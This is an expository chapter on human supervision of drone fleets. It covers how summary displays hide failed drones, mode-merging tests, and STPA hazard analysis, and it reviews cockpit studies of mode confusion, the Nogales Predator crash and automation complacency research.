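Software can divide a search area equally among 20 drones and, if one fails, split its unfinished share among the rest. If one fails at the start, the other 19 each do 20/19 of their original work and the mission takes about 5% longer, so a one-hour search ends a little over three minutes late. If the drone fails halfway through, the delay is about a minute and a half. Every progress bar still reaches 100%, and a headwind could easily cause the same delay.

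The first losses are easy to overlook because they add the least time. Two failures at the start add 11% to the mission time, five add 33%, and ten double it. Batteries may run out well before the time doubles. If each drone carries enough for 10% more flying than planned, the fleet can absorb one early loss but not two, and after the second the remaining drones may all run short at about the same time. The fleet then reaches its limit much as the worn motor did at full power, and the progress bar does not show it beforehand. Bainbridge's objection to graceful degradation applies here too.

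Of the three ways to hide a failure, redistribution should be the easiest to fix. The software usually has to detect that a drone has stopped doing its work before reassigning that work, so a designer only needs to show the supervisor a line such as "Drone 7 lost, area reassigned". This doesn't help if a drone keeps flying with a frozen camera, because the software detects no failure and reassigns nothing.

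### Comparing the summaries

The table gives typical values for four summaries of the same 20 drones' height readings when there is no wind. A drone counts as healthy if it is no more than 0.3 metres too high.

| | Mean | Percentage healthy | Highest reading | Spread (highest minus lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.00 m | 100% | 0.19 m | 0.37 m |
| One drone 0.3 m too high | 0.015 m | 95% or 100% | 0.31 m | 0.49 m |
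| All drones 0.3 m too high | 0.30 m | about 50% | 0.49 m | 0.37 m |
| One drone silent | 0.00 m | 95% or 100% | 0.18 m | 0.37 m |
| One camera frozen | 0.00 m | 100% | 0.19 m | 0.37 m |

The highest reading responds whether one drone or the whole fleet is out of place, so it is the best single choice here. But in a healthy fleet of 500 drones, it is typically about 0.30 metres by chance alone, so a drone 0.3 metres too high no longer stands out. It also reflects only one drone, so if a drone with a known fault has the highest reading for the whole flight, a second, smaller fault will not show.

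The percentage of healthy drones depends on details that a supervisor may never see. A drone that is 0.29 metres too high counts the same as one in perfect position. When one drone goes silent, the figure falls to 95% if the software divides by the 20 drones that took off, but stays at 100% if it divides by the 19 still in contact.

None of the four summaries changes when the camera freezes, and a cleverer formula would not help. If a fault does not affect any of the readings, it cannot affect anything calculated from them, so an alarm based on them will go off no more often than it would without the fault. A list of every reading for every drone would not reveal the fault either. In Orlando, drones without their final flight paths showed green. The only way to detect such a fault is to measure something it changes. For a camera, this could be as simple as checking whether successive pictures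 are identical.

### When one loss does not matter

A supervisor doesn't always need to know about each failed vehicle, although the argument so far assumes so. Epprecht and colleagues mention earlier work by Lanning, Montgomery and Runger on factory processes in which a shift in a single stream is rare and has little practical importance. Those engineers treat all the streams as one sample and look only for changes that affect the whole process.

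A swarm of 100 cheap drones mapping an empty field may be a similar case. If one drops out, the mission takes about 1% longer. The supervisor cannot repair it in the air, and the software has already reassigned its work. A message about the loss would distract the supervisor and change nothing. For such a fleet, a progress bar that hides the loss is arguably the better design.

That reasoning holds only if the loss is harmless. A drone that falls on a crowd can injure someone, and a cheap drone may carry the fleet's only thermal camera. A drone that keeps flying and sends back false data is worse than a lost one, because no other drone will repeat its work. The cause of the first loss may also threaten the rest of the fleet.

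A designer can partly deal with this by alerting the supervisor only when there are more losses than usual. Suppose a fleet loses one drone per mission on average, and the losses are independent. Four or more losses will then occur by chance in only about 2% of missions, so an alert at the fourth loss would seldom be false and would point to a shared cause such as icing or a bad batch of batteries. Such an alert would have come too late in Tolleson, where two delivery drones hit the same crane, because the supervisor needed to know about the first loss before the second drone took off.

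## Hazard analysis: working out what the supervisor must be told

A designer who knows that an average can hide a failed drone still has to choose which of the drone's readings to display. "Give the supervisor more feedback" is too vague to help, because nobody can check whether a display meets that requirement. Two methods produce checkable requirements. One tests whether a display merges conditions it should keep separate. The other starts from the accidents the designer wants to prevent and works back to the information the supervisor would need.

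### When a display may merge two states

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published the test in *Formal verification of human-automation interaction* (2002), where they applied it to an airliner's autopilot. The test compares two models of the machine. The first describes the machine's states, the events that move it between them, and which differences between states matter for the user's task. The second, usually much simpler, describes the machine as the user would understand it from the display and the manual. An engineer runs both models through the same events and looks for a point where the user's model leads to a wrong expectation.

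A display may therefore give two states the same label only if both call for the same response from the user, and if any event that follows leads from both to states that could also share a label.

Suppose a search display labels a drone "on task" whenever it is in its assigned area and has not reported an emergency. The label covers both a drone that is searching and one that is holding position with a dead camera. The supervisor should leave the first drone alone but send another to replace the second. The label fails because it doesn't distinguish two states that call for different responses.

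Sorting states by the response they need now is only half the test. Suppose each drone also carries a backup camera and flies back and forth in strips.

| State of the drone | Response needed now | If a camera fails |
|---|---|---|
| Searching eastward, backup camera ready | Leave it alone | It searches on the backup |
| Searching westward, backup camera ready | Leave it alone | It searches on the backup |
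| Searching on the backup camera | Leave it alone | It holds position with no camera |
| Holding position with no camera | Send another drone | No camera is left to fail |

Three of the four states need no response, but a drone searching on its backup camera still needs its own label because another camera failure would end its search. The eastward and westward states can share a label because the drone switches between them at the end of each strip and a camera failure has the same result in both. Three labels are therefore enough for the four states: "searching", "searching on backup" and "holding, no camera".

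A designer could reasonably object to the label for the backup camera. If the display switches to "holding, no camera" as soon as the second camera fails, the supervisor learns then what to do. The label helps only a supervisor who is planning ahead, such as when choosing which drone to send to the far side of a lake, so it supports what Endsley calls projection. With twenty drones on the screen, a designer may decide that the label isn't worth the clutter, but the test at least makes that choice explicit.

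The same test applies to summaries of a whole fleet. "19 of 20 drones searching" fails it because any of the twenty drones could have stopped, and the supervisor would need to send a replacement to a different place in each case. If the software sends a spare drone by itself, the supervisor has nothing to do in any of these cases, so the line passes as long as there are spares. Once they run out, the supervisor must respond to the next failure, so the display also has to show how many spares remain.

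A later NASA memorandum by Heymann and Degani, listed in Technion's publication list *Human Machine interaction (Interfaces and Procedures)*, studies how far a designer can simplify an interface. But no display is safer than the model behind it. If the engineer never thought of a frozen camera, the model has no such state, and a display that hides it will pass the test. If the model includes a frozen camera but the drone can't detect one, the test shows that the drone needs a new check before any change to the screen can help. The test also assumes that the supervisor reads the labels, so it covers information missing from the screen but not information the supervisor fails to notice. Someone also has to decide beforehand which response each state calls for.

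### Starting from the accident

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to decide what the supervisor must be told. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and the *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, explains how to use it. Older hazard analyses mostly trace accidents to parts that broke. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it also covers accidents in which every part worked as designed.

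*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example. During the descent, the lander unfolded its legs, as planned. Sensors in the footpads detected the vibration from this movement and sent a brief signal, as designed. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines, as its specification required. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 80 km/h. No data came back from the descent, so this sequence is the most likely reconstruction.

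The computer's process model, its internal picture of the lander it controlled, showed the lander on the ground when it was still in the air. A supervisor's mental model can go wrong in the same way. If the screen shows "on task" for a drone with a dead camera, a supervisor who leaves that drone alone is acting sensibly on false feedback.

### One operator, many drones

In *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) applied STPA to one operator in charge of several drones. They analysed a general model, without assuming a particular aircraft or screen, so that designers could use the results before building anything.

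The analysis has four steps. The first is to list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Johnson and colleagues named three losses: mission failure, death or permanent disabling injury, and lost or damaged equipment. Their hazards included a drone not completing its tasks or suffering structural damage, and drones flying too close together or too far apart.

For the second step they drew a control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The operator tells a fleet controller, which is software, what the mission should achieve. The fleet controller works out a plan, which the operator approves or denies, and then gives each drone its tasks. A flight controller on each drone directs the engines and sensors.

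Information returns along the same path. The drones report their health and status to the fleet controller, which passes the health and status of the fleet to the operator, along with its own proposed plans. The operator has to keep mental models of the fleet, the mission, the surroundings and the fleet controller. In this diagram no drone reports to the operator directly, so if the fleet controller is wrong about drone 7, the operator has no other source that could correct the error.

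The diagram does not specify what "fleet health and status" contains. It could be one line for twenty drones or a full page for each. Johnson and colleagues left this open deliberately, because STPA is meant to start from an abstract model and add detail later. But a designer has to work out what information the operator needs to make sure that the system's actions fit the mission, which is one of the operator's two responsibilities.

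In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: someone fails to give the command when it is needed; gives it when it is harmful; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. When the command is the approval of a plan, an operator can refuse a good plan, approve a bad one, or approve a good one so late that it no longer fits the situation. The fourth possibility doesn't apply, because an approval has no duration.

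The fourth step is to find causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. Johnson and colleagues found 130, from which they derived 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

In one published scenario, the fleet controller proposes a plan that is not urgent. The plan becomes urgent while it waits for approval because the situation changes, but the operator's screen does not show the change. Johnson and colleagues recommend that the system alert the operator when this happens. They leave open what form the alert should take and how feedback on urgent tasks should differ from feedback on other tasks.

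In another scenario, the fleet controller revises its plan so often that the operator can never finish checking one version before the next arrives. If a check takes 30 seconds and a new plan comes every 20, the operator will never approve anything. The recommendation here is that constant updates must never shut the operator out. The two remedies conflict, since each alert about a change of plan gives the operator one more thing to read. Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to repeat the analysis after adding a remedy, in case it creates a new hazard.

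In a third published scenario, a plan becomes unsuitable between approval and execution, for instance because interference delays the command to a drone. All three scenarios are about the timing of approvals, not about a supervisor who overlooks one failed drone. In a thesis on the same problem, *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, Johnson (2021) argues that older techniques cannot give recommendations early in development. STPA can also handle the failure of a single drone, but the analyst has to choose a command that concerns that drone.

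### An illustration: a drone that leaves its area

In an invented case, twenty drones are searching the land around a lake, and one supervisor can recall any of them. Drone 7 leaves its area and flies at 10 metres per second towards a crowded beach 300 metres beyond the boundary. The loss to prevent is an injury, and the hazard is a drone above people. The control structure is the one Johnson and colleagues drew.

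The unsafe control action is that the supervisor does not recall drone 7, or recalls it too late, when it has left its area and is heading for the beach. The table lists some ways this could happen and a requirement that would deal with each.

| Why the recall fails | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows only "19 of 20 drones in area" | The screen identifies any drone outside its area, with its position and heading | Fly each drone out of its area in a simulator |
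| The supervisor thinks the fleet controller sent the drone there | The screen shows whether anyone ordered the departure | Fly the same path once with an order and once without |
| Drone 7's position estimate has drifted, so it reports that it is still in its area | A source that does not use the drone's own estimate also checks its position | Feed the drone a false position |
| The report arrives too late | The departure appears on the screen within 10 seconds | Time it on a busy radio link, with one report missing |
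| The supervisor sends the recall, but the drone never receives it | The screen distinguishes "recall sent" from "turning back" | Block the command |

The requirement to show who ordered the departure also follows from Degani and Heymann's test. A drone that has strayed may follow the same path as one on an approved detour around a mast. The supervisor should recall only the drone that has strayed, and its position on a map is not enough to identify it.

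The 10-second limit leaves enough time to stop the drone within the 300 metres. The drone needs 20 metres to stop, and its reported position may be wrong by another 20, which leaves 260 metres, or 26 seconds of flight. If the supervisor takes 15 seconds to notice the departure, understand it and decide, and the command takes 1 second to reach the drone, the departure has to appear on the screen within 26 − 15 − 1 = 10 seconds.

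Several small delays can use up those 10 seconds. If the drone reports its position every 5 seconds, the fleet controller compares positions with boundaries every 5 seconds, and the screen refreshes every 2, the worst-case delay is 12 seconds. Reporting every 2 seconds reduces it to 9. But one lost report would raise it to 11, so the fleet controller would also have to compare positions every 4 seconds to stay within the limit. None of these settings looks dangerous by itself, and a different engineer might choose each one.

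A drone that stops reporting needs its own rule. Its last position may be well inside its area, and a map that keeps showing that position will look normal while the drone flies on. The screen therefore has to mark any position too old to rely on. Under this budget, the mark has to appear no more than 10 seconds after the drone was last confirmed to be inside its area.

The 15 seconds allowed for the supervisor is the least certain figure in the budget. The operators that Porat and colleagues studied detected most faults in about five seconds, but they had nothing else to do. A supervisor who first spends 30 seconds finishing work on another drone needs 45 seconds, and by then drone 7 has reached the beach even if the report was instantaneous. The designer could allow for this delay by widening the gap between the search area and the beach to 600 metres, twice the original distance. The drone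 covers 560 metres during the 45 seconds for the supervisor, 1 for the command and 10 for the report, and stopping and position error add another 40 metres.

Otherwise the drone has to stop by itself at the boundary. The supervisor would then need to know whether it had stopped, and would have to act only if it had not. If supervisors remain responsible for recalling drones, the screen should also show how many seconds remain before a recall would be too late, so that when two drones stray, the supervisor can deal with the more urgent one first.

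A drone with an automatic stop still needs an independent check on its position. If its own estimate is wrong, it will not stop at the boundary, because it calculates that it hasn't got there yet. Radar would help, as would a ground station that measures the distance to the drone, or software that compares the drone's camera pictures with a map. A second radio that transmits the position from the same satellite receiver would repeat the error. An independent check might also have caught the misplaced centre in Orlando.

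A problem similar to the one the recall command requirement addresses occurred in Melbourne, where the pilot sent the first hold command with no drones selected. A screen that shows only that someone pressed a button would look the same whether or not the command had any effect.

### When several controllers share the job

In the lake example, the fleet controller might also be able to recall a drone. The supervisor could then leave it to the fleet controller to recall drone 7 while the fleet controller waits for the supervisor to do so. Analysts using basic STPA can easily miss such gaps because they examine one controller's command at a time.

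Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, extended the method to combinations of commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the analyst considers when each would be unsafe. The analyst also considers the order in which the controllers start and stop their commands. A supervisor and twenty drones, with two commands each, would have 2⁴² combinations, or more than four trillion. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm that keeps the number manageable and automates part of the search.

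They also defined nine features of shared control for the analyst to check when looking for causes. For example, controllers may share authority over the same command or hand it over during the mission. Vehicles may join or leave the team, and connections may be made or lost. One of the nine, cognitive alignment, is how well the controllers' models of the situation match. For the lake fleet, these checks add the requirement that the screen show whether the supervisor or the software is currently responsible for recalling a stray drone.

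Kopeikin and colleagues looked for the nine features in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more of them than systems already in service, although the sample was not meant to represent all systems. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin named the full method STPA-Teaming and applied it to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The analysis identified causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This favours the method, but its developer made the comparison, and finding more causes does not necessarily mean finding more important ones.

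A related extension, STPA-Coordination, has its own list of nine elements that people and machines need in order to work together, including clear authority, communication, predictability and a common understanding of the situation. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, applied it to teams of people and autonomous systems. (This is Kip Johnson, not the Elias Johnson who studied drone fleets.)

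*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA-Coordination to a five-day course for drone operators at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, a setting closer to a working fleet. The trainees spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. They took turns as mission operator, who assigns tasks and watches what the drones find, and vehicle operator, who handles launches, landings and batteries. Together they managed up to three drones.

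Even with so few drones, the alerts sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link dropped or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue a task. They also sometimes mistook a colleague's suggestion for an order, or the reverse, especially after switching roles. Stensrud and colleagues recommend a clearer display of task status and of who has authority to command, as well as software that filters alerts and puts the important ones first.

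These observations come from real operators in a real course, which most hazard analyses lack. They also show that useful feedback can add to overload, as the alert for new detections did. However, Stensrud and colleagues do not report how often operators missed something. They write that building the analysis results into the training improved situation awareness, but give no measurements to support this.

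### Frequencies, analysts and surprises

STPA does not estimate how often a scenario will occur, so a company with 65 recommendations and money for only ten must rank them some other way. Similarly, the analysis can show that the supervisor needs a warning when a drone leaves its area, but it can't determine the right threshold on its own, because that depends partly on how often drones actually stray and how often position errors make them appear to.

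*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), an MIT thesis on the risk matrix that the US Department of Defense uses, rates how effectively designers can mitigate each scenario and uses that rating in place of the scenario's probability. Managers can rank scenarios this way, but the rating doesn't show how likely a fault is, since a fault that can be mitigated well may be common or rare. It may still be the best option for a new kind of fleet, because reliable failure rates don't exist until many fleets have flown for a long time. An invented probability would make the ranking look more exact without improving it.

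The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas (2024) states in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. The search for causal scenarios leaves the most room for judgment, and the *STPA Handbook* includes an appendix on a new model to help with it. If a later analysis of the same system finds causes that the earlier one missed, as in Kopeikin's result, a designer can't assume that a list of 130 scenarios is complete. Two teams could analyze the same fleet separately and compare their lists. The number of scenarios that only one team found would give a rough idea of how many both had missed.

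Harel (2026), a consultant, makes a broader objection in *STPD*, which is that STPA assumes designers can identify most hazardous scenarios in advance. Harel argues that this assumption no longer holds for systems whose software adapts and whose parts may each represent the situation differently. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so just 20 yes-or-no variables give more than a million states.

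The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks, because STPA starts from a few losses and a few commands rather than going through every state. A single scenario, such as "the position report is too old", covers an enormous number of states. The argument about surprises is stronger. In Melbourne, a software update had added a wind readout that neither pilot knew about, and even the most thorough analysis of the old display would not have included it.

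Harel proposes that the system keep checking during the mission whether the modes of its parts are still consistent. Designers would define a limited number of operational scenarios, and the software would compare each part's mode with the current scenario. In one of Harel's examples, a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001, a GPS unit reset itself after a battery change and replaced the target's coordinates with its own position. A check at that moment could have caught the mismatch between a strike mission and a unit that had gone back to navigation mode. But an analyst using STPA could also have identified the danger by asking when it would be unsafe to send coordinates, so the example doesn't show that it was unforeseeable.

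The proposal also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because someone still has to define the scenarios in advance. When the system cannot match the situation to any of them, Harel wants it to switch to a safe mode that allows only cautious actions, but such a mode may be hard to find for a fleet in the air. A mass return would have caused collisions in Melbourne, and in Sydney the failsafe landing reportedly put drones in the water. Switching to a safe mode is a command that can be wrong in some circumstances, so a designer would have to analyse it like any other command.

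Checks during the mission could still detect when an assumption behind an analysis fails. The budget for drone 7 assumes that position reports reach the screen within 10 seconds, that the drone flies no faster than 10 metres per second, and that the supervisor responds within 15 seconds. Software can monitor the first two and warn the supervisor when either stops being true, even if nobody foresaw the reason. The supervisor's response time is harder to monitor, because the software can measure it only when something has gone wrong or when someone stages a test.

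## Cockpit studies of mode confusion and lost situation awareness

Researchers staged faults for people supervising automation long before anyone flew fleets of drones. Much of the early work dates from around 1990, when airliners gained computers that could fly a whole planned route. The argument about fleets relies heavily on these studies, although each put one person or crew in charge of a single machine.

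### What pilots failed to notice

In a "glass cockpit", screens replace most of the dials, and the pilots fly largely by giving instructions to a flight management system. This computer can take the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. It has many modes and offers at least five ways to change altitude. Short labels on the attitude display show which modes are active.

In the late 1980s Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots about this automation. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it still surprised them, and about 20% said it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they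 did not understand. Sarter and Woods regard this as a replication, although the 45% is more than twice Wiener's figure. Inexperience may explain some of the gap, since 54% of pilots new to glass cockpits said there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with only 11% of the few who had flown one before.

The airline sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots, but only 15% answered, and pilots with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

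Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it, one at a time. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played both the co-pilot and the air traffic controller.

Most pilots handled routine jobs, such as changing the route, without difficulty, but did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the twenty said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. At that speed the autothrottle still controls the engines and would push the throttles forward again, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Only four pilots mentioned this without a prompt, and one of them knew it only as standard procedure.

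These pilots were only answering a question, so one who left out the autothrottle might still have felt the levers move in a real takeoff. The test on final approach is stronger evidence because the fault actually happened. At about 3,000 feet the simulator lost the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the glideslope symbol and guidance bars disappeared from the attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

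Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that the absence of a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault. A fleet map that only removes a lost drone's icon would have the same weakness, because nineteen icons look much like twenty.

The pilots were also unaware of some gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Pilots can work around such gaps for years by using the few modes they know well, so a good record on ordinary flights doesn't show that they could cope with an unusual flight.

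### Modes that change without a command

In the survey, 28 reports described modes that had changed without a command from the pilot. Most concerned the vertical speed mode, in which the pilot sets a rate of climb or descent. If the pilot sets too steep a climb, the aircraft slows down. Once its speed leaves the permitted range, the computer switches to level change mode, which keeps the speed within that range and lets the rate of climb vary. The aircraft may then climb at a very different rate from the one the pilot set.

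Sarter and Woods asked the twenty pilots in the simulator what climbing too steeply would lead to. Eleven of them, including all six pilots in training, couldn't give the right answer.

A pilot who presses a button expects a change and can check the display for it, but has no particular reason to look when the computer changes mode by itself. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, link the problem to flexibility, because each added mode gives the person more to know and track. A pilot using a flight management system can get into trouble without doing anything, whereas in the word processors examined in early studies of mode errors, a mistake about the mode did no harm until the user typed something.

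*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what comes next. An accurate label helps a supervisor identify the mode but does little for prediction. A drone marked "inspecting" may turn for home twenty seconds later because its battery has reached a limit. A label such as "inspecting, returns in 20 seconds" would warn the supervisor before the mode changed. The software can give this warning only for changes it can predict, such as a return caused by a falling battery, and not for a lost radio link.

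The 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, India, appears to have involved an unexpected change of this kind. According to Sarter and Woods, the aircraft was on approach and within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had selected. In that band, selecting a lower altitude both set a new target and put the aircraft into open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the airspeed by lowering the nose. The pilot probably did not know that the aircraft was inside the 200-foot band, and so had no reason to expect a new mode or to look for its label. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late for the idling engines to recover enough power.

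Pilots could enter open descent in at least two other ways, each by pulling a knob. A pilot who had learned only those would reasonably believe that turning a dial could not trigger it. But Sarter and Woods took the facts from a trade-magazine article about the investigators' data rather than from the official inquiry, and they inferred what the pilot knew or expected. The case shows how a mode can change unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence than an official finding that mode confusion caused the crash.

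### Nogales: one lever with two functions

The official record is better for a Predator B drone that crashed in Arizona on 25 April 2006 while patrolling the border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. According to FlightGlobal, the drone's ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from one, and a second operator ran the camera from the other. Either console could control the aircraft, so what a console's condition lever did depended on whether that console was being used to fly the aircraft or run the camera.

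| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Camera iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Camera iris locked |
| Back | Propeller blades turned edge-on to the airflow | Camera iris narrows |

During the flight the pilot's console locked up, and he transferred control to the camera console. The lever there typically stood in the middle. According to Aviation Accident Summaries, the checklist required the pilot to move it forward before the transfer, to match the lever on his own console. He did not use the checklist and later said he had been in a hurry. The lever stayed where it was during the transfer, but its function changed from locking the camera's iris to cutting off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

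The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. In a crewed aircraft, the sudden quiet when the engine stopped would have been a strong clue. He shut down the radio link from the ground so that the aircraft would start its automatic lost-link routine, which included a climb, but without engine power it kept descending. It hit the ground at about 03:50, about 19 km from Nogales airport, and nobody was hurt (AeroSafety World, 2007).

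The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of a flight instructor whose presence was a condition of his approval to fly. The console had also locked up repeatedly before, and nobody had fixed it. The checklist called for a pilot at each console during a transfer, and SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* adds that an avionics technician should have stood in as co-pilot to help with the checklist, which did not happen either.

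The crash closely fits the textbook description of a mode error, in which the same control does different things in different modes, although the probable cause concerns procedure and supervision, not modes. The pilot did not notice that the lever, which was in plain view, was in the wrong position. He then noticed the descent but did not understand it. A single line such as "engine stopped: fuel valve closed" could have shown him the cause.

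A forcing function, which blocks the user from continuing until a problem is fixed, could have prevented the shutdown. Sarter and Woods warn that forcing functions work only if the software can tell which action is right, because otherwise they interrupt people at the wrong times. At Nogales, the software would have needed only a simple rule, that the new console's settings match those already in force on the aircraft. Fleet supervisors also hand vehicles over to one another, for example at a change of shift, and a single transfer could apply one wrong setting to every drone on the console.

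### Watching automation that mostly works

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America studied how well people catch the errors of a system that usually works. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues asked 24 adults to keep a target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervise software that monitored four gauges, all on one screen.

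Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, each moving a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the pointer and press a key. The fault disappeared by itself after ten seconds. Like an "all systems green" status, the green light meant only that the software had detected no fault, even when a gauge showed one.

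For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, 14 of the 16 for some and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, the people with varying software caught significantly more of the faults it missed. From the fifth block on they caught more than 80%, while the people with constant software caught far fewer. When the experimenters turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-software group improved but did not catch up.

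It made no significant difference whether the constant software missed two faults per ten-minute block or seven. This is surprising, since people whose software missed seven had plenty of evidence that it was unreliable. However, both subgroups were small, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed opinion of automation that always performs the same way and stop checking it, whereas changes in its performance keep them from settling on an opinion.

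Two features of the experiment probably lowered the scores. Participants were instructed to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so someone who neglected the gauges was partly doing as asked. A person who missed a fault never found out, because the pointer returned to the middle by itself and the light stayed green. Both features applied to everyone, so they don't explain the difference between the groups, but they may explain why the people with constant software did not correct themselves.

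Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern in two experiments with 40 people. The first experiment appears to be the 1992 one published again, so the two papers are probably not independent replications. The 1993 paper also limits the finding, because people detected faults the software missed very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

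In the fleet study by Porat and colleagues, operators only had to monitor the health of their aircraft. The 1993 result suggests that they might have done much worse if they had also had to plan routes and check pictures.

It's harder to say how the finding applies to modern drones, whose software rarely misses as many as one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that people might also fail to take over well from software that is 99% reliable or better, but did not test this. Nobody could run the same experiment at that level in a few hours, because at 16 faults per ten minutes the software would miss only about one fault an hour.

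In a related experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those who had been less aware of the situation took longer. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on a problem to passively watching the system solve it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

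*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examines intermediate levels of automation, in which the person and the automation share the work so that the person stays involved. This is hard to apply to a fleet. A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on a decision for each of twenty drones needs ten minutes to get through them all, and is out of the loop for any one drone 95% of the time.

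### From one cockpit to many vehicles

Five vehicles with six modes each can be in 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of modes, but the supervisor only has to know each vehicle's current mode, which is five things at a time. Someone who can remember a four-digit code can remember one of these combinations. The number of combinations matters more to an engineer who has to test how the vehicles behave together.

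The drones' modes keep changing, and even a small rate of error in tracking them adds up across a fleet. If a supervisor is right about any given drone's mode 95% of the time, and mistakes about different drones are independent, the chance of being right about all of them at once is 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% for five drones and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% for twenty.

Fleet supervisors also lack the motion, noise and vibration that alert a pilot to a change. The cockpit studies do not measure how much this matters, because Sarter and Woods used a simulator that did not move. Their pilots were already relying mostly on screens, which makes the results easier to apply to a ground station. The Nogales crash suggests that the missing cues can matter a great deal.

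Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target for it, but only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did. A supervisor of identical drones could gain experience quickly, since what they learned from one drone would apply to the rest. However, the pilots in the survey had trouble even with aircraft of a single type. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and pilots made 54 reports of data-entry problems, most of which arose because a format that worked in one version failed in another. A supervisor whose fleet was halfway through a software update would face such differences on one screen at the same time.

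A fleet supervisor has one advantage over a pilot, who has no second aircraft to compare with. If nineteen drones show "inspecting" and one shows "manual", the odd one stands out. This helps only if the vehicles are doing the same job and the display shows each vehicle's mode.

### Do the labels explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object that situation awareness and complacency are labels that explain nothing. For example, it is circular to say that the crew at Bangalore missed the mode change because they had lost awareness of the mode, since the evidence that they had lost awareness is that they missed the change.

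Sarter and Woods had taken a similar view in 1993, although they used the term "situation awareness" themselves. They called it "just a label" for several mental activities, such as directing attention and keeping track of several influences at once, and thought researchers should study those activities instead of looking for a better definition.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied, in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, that the concepts are useful and have empirical support. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris is a good example. It measured awareness separately from decision time, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated. Awareness is therefore more than a circular label, because it led to a prediction that could have failed. The link is still a correlation, though, and something else, such as low effort, might have affected both.

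Xu and colleagues froze a simulation to ask questions, a method that Sarter and Woods object to. Asking a question shows people what is relevant, so the answers measure what they can recall when prompted rather than what they would have thought of by themselves. This may have inflated the scores in the *FleetScape* study, but it doesn't easily explain why scores on individual drones fell faster than scores on the mission as the fleet grew, because the pilots were asked about both.

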